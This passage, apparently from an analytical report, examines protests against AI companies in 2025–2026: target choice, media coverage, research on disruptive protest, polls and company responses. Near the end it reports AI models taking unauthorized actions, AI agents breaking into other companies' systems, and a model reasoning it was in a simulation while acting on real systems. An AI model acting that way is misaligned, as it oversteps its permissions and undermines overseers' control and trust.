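value of protesting = chance that the company yields × (danger removed if it does − danger added because rivals gain)

The numbers below are invented, and the units of danger are arbitrary. A safety-minded company has a 10% chance of yielding. Its stopping would remove 40 units of danger, but less careful rivals would gain customers and staff, which adds back 20:

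10% × (40 − 20) = 2

An indifferent company has only a 2% chance of yielding. It takes fewer precautions, so its stopping would remove 60 units. The companies that took its place would mostly be more careful, so their gain adds back only 10:

2% × (60 − 10) = 1

On these numbers, the safety-minded company is the better target. But the two would be equally good targets if the indifferent company's chance of yielding were 4% instead of 2%, and nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to distinguish 2% from 4%.

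The assumption about rivals matters even more, because it can make a successful protest harmful. If the gain to rivals adds 30 units of danger instead of 20, the two companies are again equal. If it adds 50, protesting against the safety-minded company makes everyone less safe:

10% × (40 − 50) = −1

Its responsiveness, which was the reason for choosing it, then becomes a reason to leave it alone.

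Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 shows how hard this number is to estimate. Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted use of its AI, and its rival OpenAI gained directly by replacing it as a supplier. But workers at OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft asked their employers to refuse as well, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). If those employers had agreed, Anthropic's stand would have restrained its rivals instead of helping them.

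A smaller demand, such as a safety report, avoids most of this problem because it gives rivals very little. Suppose publishing a report removes 5 units of danger and adds none, and that the safety-minded company has a 30% chance of agreeing and the indifferent one 5%. The expected reductions in danger are then 1.5 and 0.25 units. Callender's warning label was therefore a more sensible demand to make of Anthropic than a unilateral halt, although the label would do much less good if the company agreed.

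### Whether pressing Anthropic punishes candor

Critics worry that singling out Anthropic punishes the company for being honest. Callender wanted Anthropic to tell its customers what it had already told investors, and he could not have embarrassed a company that had told investors nothing. Anthropic had also disclosed in its November filing that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement. Davis reported that this disclosure prompted a public statement accusing the company of being disingenuous about safety. Executives at other companies might conclude that they should disclose less.

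In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, the blogger awestover describes coming to regret an earlier focus on the company. awestover credits Anthropic and DeepMind with having a better safety culture than OpenAI and with making sacrifices as a sign that they care, and advises people who insist on making AI more capable to do it at Anthropic, with DeepMind as second choice.

Defenders of the protests could cite that advice as evidence for their side. If people who fear extinction send engineers to Anthropic, its reputation is helping it build what they fear. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours has also recommended jobs there, and wealthy supporters of AI safety were among its early investors. Engineers who would be ashamed to work for a careless company can join Anthropic with a clear conscience, and legislators may be reassured that a responsible company is among the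 leading developers. A protest outside xAI would not change these effects of Anthropic's reputation.

The reply is a good reason to question Anthropic's reputation, but protesters can do that without attacking its honesty. Trazzi's group criticized Anthropic for dropping its commitment to pause. The criticism may have made companies more reluctant to make promises, but it gave them no reason to regret issuing warnings. Calling the warnings hypocritical is riskier, because they are some of the best evidence protesters have. So far, candor seems to have done companies little harm. Anthropic told investors that AI could be catastrophic and then held the largest IPO on record.

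### All the companies at once

Marching on several companies avoids singling out the most candid one. Trazzi proposed his conditional pause only to Demis Hassabis in 2025, then to Amodei, Altman and Musk in March 2026. Futurism reported that nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic during the March protest. According to Stop The AI Race, Hassabis had said shortly before it that he would be open to the idea, but that international coordination was one of the main obstacles. The group took this as proof that "public pressure works", but Hassabis spoke months after the 2025 fast, and the group offered no evidence that the fast had influenced him.

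A conditional pause begins only when every company has joined, so the least willing company matters most. Suppose that four companies each have an 80% chance of joining and a fifth has a 5% chance, and that they decide independently. The chance that all five join is about 2%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02

If protesters raised the chance at each of the first four companies to 90%, the total would rise to about 3%. If they instead raised only the fifth company's chance, from 5% to 10%, the total would rise to about 4%. On these assumptions, people who want a conditional pause should spend less time outside Anthropic and more on xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers.

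If Hassabis made the promise, Altman might find it harder to refuse, because companies watch one another. That is a good reason to start with whoever seems most willing. Some skeptics of the 2025 fasts doubted that this pressure would work, and one thought a response from Hassabis would not make Amodei look any worse. Even if the approach works, protesters must eventually persuade the reluctant companies. Trazzi's July marchers asked for a pledge that depended on China stopping too, but their route left out xAI.

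### The most famous company

A critic of Reichstadter's fast complained that Anthropic was not even the most famous company neglecting AI safety. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was much better known in 2025. By November 2026 the difference in fame was smaller, and Anthropic's IPO gave reporters a reason to be outside its headquarters even without a protest.

A company's fame also attracts protesters whose demands have little to do with it. KQED reported that about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI during the October walkout with signs about water and the power of big technology companies. OpenAI could not have given them the federal regulation they wanted, but passersby could tell from its name what the protest was about. The Bellevue protest was also part of a wider campaign, much of it against data centers.

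### Suppliers, investors and governments

PauseAI chose Microsoft for its first protest partly because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Investors can influence a company, as Trazzi believed Amazon did at Anthropic. In the Pentagon dispute, one coalition of workers asked their employers to refuse the military's terms in any new contracts signed by the employers or "the frontier labs they invest in". But an investor with shares in one AI company has a reason to want it to beat the others.

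A chipmaker that supplies several developers could slow all of them together, so none would gain much on the rest. But it would have to turn away some of its best customers, and this might not slow Google much, since Google designs its own chips. None of the protests in the table took place at a chipmaker.

Governments can restrain every company in their territory. Axios reported that by September 2026, AI executives and researchers were urging governments and other outside institutions to impose restraint. If they were sincere, protesters outside their offices were pressing people who already agreed with them. Otherwise, a company's lobbying office may be a better place to protest than its headquarters, because that is where the company tries to influence the rules.

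*Michael Trazzi's quick takes* proposed a march that would cover both kinds of target in one morning, starting at OpenAI, stopping at Anthropic and ending at City Hall.

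## Media coverage and public reaction

Few people ever walk past a protest outside an AI company, so most of those it reaches will read about it or watch a clip. Michaël Trazzi chose a hunger strike partly for this reason. He had found an earlier one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. Protesters put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying", he said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

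### Which protests make the news

Only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, came to the press conference Stop AI held on the morning Wynd Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, as she had learned her court date only the previous Thursday. When she went to jail that August, she spoke to Democracy Now! from her cell block, and news sites in Britain and Israel ran stories about her.

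She was making the same argument about the same blockade, but the jail term was new, and IBTimes UK put "First Person Jailed for Anti-AI Protest" in its headline. The next protester to spend a week in jail may get much less attention because they will not be the first.

Stop AI had also received unwelcome national news coverage in late 2025, when Sam Kirchner disappeared and OpenAI locked down its offices.

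Hunger strikes get a lot of coverage relative to the number of people involved. By the fifth day of Elliot Callender's fast, the technology sites Tom's Hardware and Gizmodo had written about him, and a Ukrainian site had picked up the story. PauseAI's London march that month also got foreign coverage, in Turkey and Venezuela, but it involved about 1,000 people.

No published study appears to compare how much news coverage or how many web searches different types of AI protest attract. Researchers have made such comparisons for Just Stop Oil, the British climate group that blocked roads and interrupted sporting events between 2022 and 2025. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) searched a news database and found that British newspapers mentioned the group far more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In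 April 2023, Just Stop Oil got more coverage than Extinction Rebellion, even though Extinction Rebellion held a London march that month at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest.

Coverage of Just Stop Oil also rose when courts sentenced its members, particularly in July 2024, when five of them received four to five years in prison. The attention to Kaufmyn's jailing fits that pattern. But unlike Just Stop Oil, which protested in places full of spectators and cameras, such as Wimbledon, Stop AI locked the door of a closed office on a Saturday.

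### What the coverage explains

Just Stop Oil wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Of the articles that mentioned the group, only about 14% also mentioned licenses, and the database that indexed the articles classified more of them under civil unrest than under any other subject. Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023 and found that 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately.

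As Just Stop Oil became better known, less of its coverage stated its demand clearly. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned the group did so. In June 2023, only two of 34 did, even though the Guardian was one of the newspapers friendliest to the group. Most of the later articles were about measures to suppress the protests, the group's links with the businessman Dale Vince or the Labour Party, or an England cricketer removing a protester from the field.

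No comparable study of AI protest coverage seems to exist, so the share of articles that explain the risk is unknown. Reports vary a lot. Democracy Now! followed its short recording of Kaufmyn with a long interview with Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on superintelligence. In terms a viewer with no background could have followed, Leahy explained how engineers train AI systems and how recursive self-improvement might lead to superintelligence.

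Kaufmyn spent only about a sentence on extinction before turning to other harms. The program's written introduction quoted her on some of those harms, such as surveillance and job losses, but not on extinction. She also said that technology executives expect to become immortal by being uploaded to computers, a claim that was easier for skeptics to attack than her main argument.

Davis covered Callender's hunger strike in an article that takes about two minutes to read. The article briefly defines recursive self-improvement but wrongly describes instrumental convergence as the idea that AI can reach its goals in unanticipated ways, so readers would not learn why anyone thinks an AI might resist being switched off.

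Gazetteer SF explained Kaufmyn's legal defense and quoted her on Sam Altman's warning about AI. But it described Guido Reichstadter as repeating "boilerplate statements", at times close to tears, and gave little of his reasoning. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), an academic catalog of disputes over AI, lists his 2025 hunger strike but records his demand as a pause until safety and regulation structures were in place, although he had asked Anthropic to stop.

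A group's name may be the only part of its message that most people remember. "Just Stop Oil" sounded like a demand to end all oil use at once, and many people seem to have taken it that way. "Stop AI" could cause the same confusion, because the group wants to ban superintelligence or AGI, not every chatbot. PauseAI's name is closer to its demand.

### Experiments on disruptive protest

In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff tested how people respond to what they call extreme protest, meaning actions that seem harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. They ran six experiments, which had 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and the tactics included blocking highways and vandalizing property.

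*Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020) describes six experiments in which people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also became less supportive of its central cause. People thought the extreme tactics were immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified less with the movement. This happened largely regardless of their previous views, even among natural sympathizers.

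In a later pair of studies, Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain to read about either a peaceful climate rally or climate activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The more extreme protest could turn readers against the activists, but the researchers found no sign that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

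#### The effect on moderate groups

Radicals may lose support themselves while helping a more moderate group, which is called a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 participants. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The description of the moderate group was always the same, but the other group used either peaceful or radical tactics.

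In the animal rights experiment, the radicals blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and poured blood on delivery trucks. In the climate experiment, they damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. In both experiments, participants who read about radical tactics gave the moderate group more support.

The gain was small. Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates rose from 69.31 to 73.15, and the standard deviation was about 27.8:

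(73.15 − 69.31) / 27.8 ≈ 0.14

The figure was also 0.14 in the animal rights experiment. The radicals' own losses in that experiment were much larger, about 0.5 standard deviations. Support for the movement's broader aims did not change measurably in either experiment.

Radical tactics produced this effect, but the moderate group did not reliably gain support when the other group made a radical demand, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year instead of phasing it out gradually. Simpson and colleagues think people may treat a group's actions as better evidence of its character than its demands.

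Other researchers have found less consistent results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave fake newspaper articles to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. The radicals raised support for moderates in the British study, which concerned university catering. In the American study, on fracking, the radicals mainly lost support themselves.

#### Evidence from real protests

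In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking London's M25 motorway. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the campaign. Within two weeks, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group.

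This link appeared outside a laboratory, with organisations that people knew. But there was no comparison group that had missed the news, so something else could explain the link. Someone who started paying more attention to climate news that fortnight might have noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth for separate reasons. Berglund and colleagues write that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

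Disruptive protests may affect attitudes to moderate activists only briefly. For *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (2026), Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues used an AI model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They examined how coverage of the Last Generation, which blocked roads, related to attitudes to Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorized marches. In the month after heavier coverage of the Last Generation, news articles and comments in left-leaning outlets became more favorable to Fridays for Future than otherwise expected, while comments in right-leaning outlets became less favorable. The researchers did not find this pattern over longer periods.

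### Why the results can all be true

The studies appear to disagree mostly because they measured support for different groups. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff asked people about the movement using the extreme tactics, while Ostarek and colleagues asked about another organization. Simpson and colleagues measured support for both and found that the radicals lost support while the moderates gained some.

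Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff usually found that extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself, but Nylund's team and Simpson's did not. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that timing could explain some of the mixed results in this field. A laboratory experiment usually records a first reaction to an unfamiliar group, which may be mostly annoyance, whereas people who have seen similar protests on the news for months may have got used to them.

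A further problem is that experimenters make everyone read about a protest. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that in real life a disruptive protest reaches many more people than a peaceful one. Say that 10,000 people read about a rally and a net 2% of them become supporters, while a million read about a blockade and a net 0.5% do:

10,000 × 2% = 200

1,000,000 × 0.5% = 5,000

The blockade gains far more supporters, although the average reader likes it less. But wide coverage also multiplies a bad reaction. If the blockade puts off a net 0.5% of the million people who read about it, it loses 5,000 supporters. Ozden's argument therefore works only if people who read about a disruptive protest end up more supportive than people who never heard of it.

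Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a randomized trial on the effects of reading news about disruptive environmental protests. The researchers picked 100 real British news articles about such protests, favoring those with more readers. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

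The share of readers who named the environment as one of Britain's top problems rose by 13 percentage points from a baseline of 13%. Average support for three environmental policies rose by 3 points from 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 points from 54%. Concern about climate change did not measurably change.

The articles made people somewhat more favorable to the policies but less willing to identify with the people campaigning for them. This result is more useful to activists who mainly want a law than to those who need recruits. Nobody knows how long either effect lasts or whether it grows as people read more articles.

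### What carries over to AI

In 2023, *Go Mobilize*, a study of protests against genetically modified crops, noted that no significant research existed on whether AI protests work. No published survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how the public reacts to an AI protest, so studies of climate protests are the best available guide.

Experiments involving several very different causes found that people dislike disruptive protesters more than peaceful ones, and this is the finding most likely to apply to protests against AI companies. Stop AI's blockades may have provoked a milder reaction than the tactics in the experiments, because the group did not throw stones or delay commuters. Fewer people heard about the blockades for the same reason.

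The radical flank effect is less certain to apply to AI protests. Friends of the Earth was already large and well known when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25. PauseAI is much less familiar, and somebody who has barely heard of either group could easily confuse it with Stop AI, and so would not prefer it for obeying the law. Going by Simpson's results, Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look more reasonable, but Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not.

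Opponents can also link moderates to radicals on purpose. In 2023 a Conservative minister, Grant Shapps, called Britain's Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" while defending new oil and gas licenses. Support for a ban on those licenses fell that summer, mainly among Conservative voters, but had recovered by early 2025. Few people knew what Just Stop Oil was asking for, so Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments caused the fall.

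Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a mass movement on AI safety, warned that a popular campaign would risk associating reasonable organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, told Transformer that radicals can raise a subject's profile for everyone, but violence can tarnish the whole movement. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but brought much more attention to home insulation.

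Climate protesters also faced a public whose opinions were largely settled. In Berglund's survey, 82% of people in Britain agreed that climate change was an important issue, so protesters had little room to increase concern. Opinions about superintelligence are newer and probably less firm, so a memorable protest could shift them more, in either direction.

None of these experiments included a hunger strike. Someone who fasts harms only themselves, so people may not react as they do to a blocked road. They might feel sympathy, or decide that the striker is unwell.

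#### Whether extinction is a good message

Researchers have tested how people respond to arguments about AI, but not to protests. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Participants read about one of several harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index that set environmental harm at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act.

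*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) recommends campaigning on everyday harms and suggests why warnings of extinction may be less persuasive. It argues that people avoid thinking about their own death, that they find rapid, accelerating change hard to imagine, and that a story in which everyone dies leaves nobody to rescue.

This is a problem for protesters whose signs say that AI will kill everyone, but it doesn't settle what they should say. A message that is usually weak can be strong after alarming news. Six months after the trial, tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK after Jacob Coxon warned of extinction. Talk of catastrophe also doesn't seem to distract people from other harms. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but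 no less concerned about more immediate problems.

### What the polls show

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". The poll had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

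About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

Many people share the protesters' worry that AI is moving too fast, but the poll doesn't show how many would accept a complete pause, and it included no questions about protests. Someone with that worry may still want companies to keep training new models, or may oppose Stop AI's blockades.

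The closest thing to a poll on AI protest asked whether people expected civil unrest, not whether they approved of it. One in five people in Britain, and a third of university students, thought AI would create civil unrest, according to Intelligent Insurer's *One fifth of British public think AI fears will spark civil unrest* (2026). The article linked the result to the insurer Beazley's prediction of protests at data centers.

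#### Why protests can't take the credit

Most Americans were worried about AI before they could have heard of the movement, so the September poll doesn't show that three years of protest succeeded. In July 2023, when PauseAI was two months old, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to a poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

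It is also hard to tell how much concern has risen, because pollsters ask different questions of different groups. In mid-September 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters in another poll thought AI was moving too fast. That was 14 points higher than the result from two weeks earlier, but the earlier poll covered all adults, so the difference doesn't show that concern rose by that much. A Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries even found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years.

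Where concern did rise, it had many causes other than the protests. During the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, and industry leaders called for a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also describes political fights over data centers and fears about jobs. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the article, thought his job might disappear and imagined a continuous line of self-driving trucks on the interstate.

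Larger crowds may also be a result of public concern, since people who are already frightened join protests, as happened in London that autumn. Protests might still have added to that concern by giving reporters something to film or by making worry about the danger seem less eccentric, but the polls cannot separate their effect from other causes.

### The study that would settle it

Surveying people before and after a large protest would be a first step toward measuring its effect on public opinion. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes how Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov to do this for climate protests, with three surveys of about 2,000 people each. PauseAI announces its marches in advance, so a pollster would have time to prepare. But an AI accident or resignation in the same week could also change opinion, making the protest's effect harder to isolate.

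A randomized trial like Vandeweerdt's would avoid that problem. Researchers could divide people at random into four groups:

- One group reads nothing.
- Another reads a real article about an AI accident or a researcher's warning, with no protest in it.
- Another reads a real article about a lawful march.
- The last reads a real article about a blockade or hunger strike.

All four groups would then answer the same questions about a pause, PauseAI and Stop AI, and say what they thought each organization wanted. They would answer again a month later. Comparing the answers of people who read the protest articles with those of people who read about an accident or warning would show whether a protest adds anything to the effect of news about AI itself.

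The trial would have to be large, because the effects are probably small. By a common rule of thumb, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a change of 3 percentage points from a starting level of 50% need this many people in each group:

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

A trial with four groups would need almost 18,000 people. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding proposal for tests of AI messages, budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each. At that price, recruiting for all four groups would cost about $150,000. The researchers would also need to know how many people read each kind of article, since a trial can measure how an article affects a reader but not how many readers a protest reaches.

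## How the companies responded and whether their behavior changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published more about safety or slowed some of their work since protesters first came to their offices, but none has publicly credited a protest for the change.

### Silence, statements and police

Anthropic mostly kept quiet about the hunger strikes. The San Francisco Standard reported that the company had still not responded publicly almost two weeks into Guido Reichstadter's fast in September 2025. According to Particle News, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind immediately answered reporters who asked about the fasts that month. Anthropic also gave no immediate answer when Davis asked about Elliot Callender's fast in November 2026.

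Google DeepMind's communications director, Amanda Carl Pratt, eventually told The Verge that people would have different views about AI and that safety had always been a priority. PauseAI had received much the same reply after its mock trial in June 2025. Carl Pratt did not address the promise that Michaël Trazzi wanted from Demis Hassabis.

OpenAI responded to blockades by calling the police, and it went to court over the subpoena for Sam Altman. Its lockdown in November 2025 was a response to alleged threats by one man, not to a protest.

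Police also turned out for protests at Anthropic. On November 9, 2026, about a dozen people from climate and community groups entered the lobby of its New York office with a banner reading "Block the IPO", and another dozen or two marched outside. *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026) includes a photograph of officers standing across the lobby from the protesters. Ten days later in San Francisco, after arresting people who had blocked the lobby doors, officers formed a wall in front of the entrance, Pho reported. It is unclear from either account whether Anthropic had asked for the police.

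No chief executive is known to have met a hunger striker. The most senior person who reportedly talked to one was the DeepMind researcher David Silver. The protesters Trazzi and Callender both described some employees as sympathetic, but this is their own account. Employees who publicly criticized their companies did so in other ways. More than 600 people at Google signed an open letter against its 2026 deal with the Pentagon, and DeepMind workers turned to a union to try to end military use of the company's AI, according to Fortune (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before protesting outside it.

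### How to tell whether a protest worked

A company may do what protesters want for reasons that have nothing to do with them. Four kinds of evidence help to tell the difference:

- The company made its decision after the protest, and soon enough for a connection to be plausible.
- Someone inside the company, or an internal document, gives the protest as a reason.
- The company did what the protesters asked for, not just something else that might make AI safer.
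- Similar companies that faced no protest did not do the same.

There is strong evidence that protest led to Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018. Google gave up the contract after its employees protested against it, the head of its cloud business reportedly blamed the backlash, and other contractors took over the work. The role of protest is less clear in Microsoft's 2025 decision to cut off services to an Israeli military unit, because a newspaper's investigation came before the largest protests.

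Even when a protest works, testimony from executives is the evidence most likely to be missing, because saying that a hunger strike changed their minds would invite another one. Decisions can also be hard to date, because companies sometimes announce a change weeks after making it.

### Demands that companies refused

Most of the protesters' demands got nowhere.

| Demand | Company and date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
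|---|---|---|
| End work with the Pentagon | OpenAI, February 2024 | OpenAI supplies AI for classified military systems |
| Give up building AGI | OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | The work continues |
| Stop frontier development, or at least meet Reichstadter | Anthropic, September 2025 | No sign of either |
| Cancel the IPO | Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic went public ten days later |
| Put "AI might kill everyone" on every product | Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic has announced no such warning |

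The warning label would have been the easiest of these demands to grant, but one of the most visible. According to InternetUA, it would have reached about 250 million people.

Protesters had spent two years asking OpenAI to turn down military work. By May 2026, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar Pentagon contracts, and only Anthropic had refused, Fortune reported. The Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. No AI safety protest had asked Anthropic to refuse; its own management made that decision.

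OpenAI did make a small concession. In early March 2026, days after the deal, Altman said the company would add wording to the contract against surveillance of Americans, and he admitted that he had rushed the announcement. Protesters outside OpenAI's office were calling for limits like these, but so were customers who were canceling their ChatGPT subscriptions, and Altman did not single out the protesters in his comments.

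When a company does what protesters asked, the protest isn't necessarily the reason. In September 2023, Holly Elmore's group held a small protest calling on Meta to stop publishing its model weights. In April 2026, Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, which met the demand at least for that model. But Meta had published several generations of models in the meantime, and the commercial value of a model that rivals can't copy is a more likely explanation than a small protest two and a half years earlier.

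### Google's safety reports after June 2025

PauseAI had more success with Google. It had asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, set a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers.

Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025 and published a model card at the same time, although the model was officially a "preview". The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had come three weeks after that model's release. In its announcement of Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it had given the UK's AI Security Institute early access, and it named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its independent assessors.

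Google had named its testers without reporters having to press for the names, and a government body had seen the model before the public did. That meets much of the third request and, for this model, the purpose of the first. Google does not appear to have published a timetable.

Google gave TIME the names of the same three companies in August, when the magazine was preparing its story about the parliamentarians' letter. Three months later, Google volunteered them. The letter grew directly out of the June protest, so this is fairly good evidence that the campaign changed what Google discloses, though nobody at Google has said so.

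Regulation is the main alternative explanation. At the end of July 2025, Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits signatories to giving regulators a safety report on each of their most capable models. In September, California's SB 53 became law, and from January 2026 it required large developers to publish safety information when they released a new frontier model. Google would soon have had to report promptly in any case. Companies that PauseAI had not targeted were also moving in this direction. xAI, for example, published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after the release, without a protest at its offices. The new rules explain why Google published its model card sooner better than the campaign does, but they do less to explain why Google named particular testers in a product announcement.

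Hassabis later asked for much more than PauseAI had requested of his company. In July 2026 he proposed a US-led watchdog that would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, wherever it was made. Under that rule, Google could not have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before showing it to a government institute. But the watchdog would control only releases, so companies could still train any model they liked.

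### The conditional pause

In January 2026, four months after Trazzi's fast, Hassabis came close to making the promise that Trazzi had asked for. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulators and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate as AGI came near.

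The condition in Chang's question was almost the same as Trazzi's. Hassabis's answer was weaker than the one Trazzi wanted, because supporting a pause in principle doesn't commit DeepMind to stop. Hassabis also said he had held this view for years and had already stated it publicly, which makes it less likely that the fast changed his mind. The protests may have helped draw attention to the question, but the call for a pause had been familiar since the open letter of 2023, and no one has shown that Chang got it from a hunger striker.

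In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if it could not keep its precautions in step with its models' abilities. The commitment had been part of its safety policy since 2023. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Promises of this kind were supposed to work partly through embarrassment, because a company that had publicly called a model unsafe to train without certain safeguards would, in theory, hurry to build them.

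Reichstadter's fast five months earlier, if it affected this policy at all, did not stop Anthropic from dropping a promise it had already made. A conditional pause, which Trazzi's marchers demanded in March, is meant to address the reason Kaplan gave.

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and researcher Marina Favaro wrote that it would be "good for the world" to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, though this was not a promise to do either. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* noted that Anthropic had begun the process of going public the same week. No one has reported that Clark and Favaro mentioned the march in March, and they had a more obvious reason to write, since their subject was how much of Anthropic's research its own models were taking over.

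In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but Anthropic alone would decide whether that condition had been met. Altman and Musk have made no public promise of a conditional pause either.

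### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work that summer, without waiting for each other or for anyone else.

On August 14, Anthropic disclosed that it did not plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", which seemed stronger than its best public one. The company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first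 in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic also paused some of its work after three incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions. It halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. For several weeks, it also suspended the riskier parts of those models' reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The public learned of this from a company blog post on September 1, by which time most of the training had resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anyone protesting outside Anthropic during those weeks might have been demanding a pause without knowing that a partial one was under way.

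OpenAI went further in late September, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Little besides the timing suggests that the protests influenced the companies' decisions. Protesters had marched to both companies on July 11, and students had occupied the lobby below OpenAI's Washington office on August 10. But the July marchers wanted a pledge covering every company, and the students wanted politicians to refuse the industry's money. Each company attributed its decision to its own models' behavior, which is documented in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had kept reasoning that it was in a simulation while it was acting on real systems, which the company described as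 "motivated reasoning".

The available testimony from the industry doesn't credit the protesters. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the two companies' pauses as a direct result of an open letter on pacing AI development. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked, "Pacing the frontier success story?" He added that next time the companies should act before any "absurd loss of control events". Roon was giving an opinion on social media, not a firsthand account of the decision, but he cited the letter and the accidents without mentioning the marches.

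### Anthropic's delay of November 30, 2026

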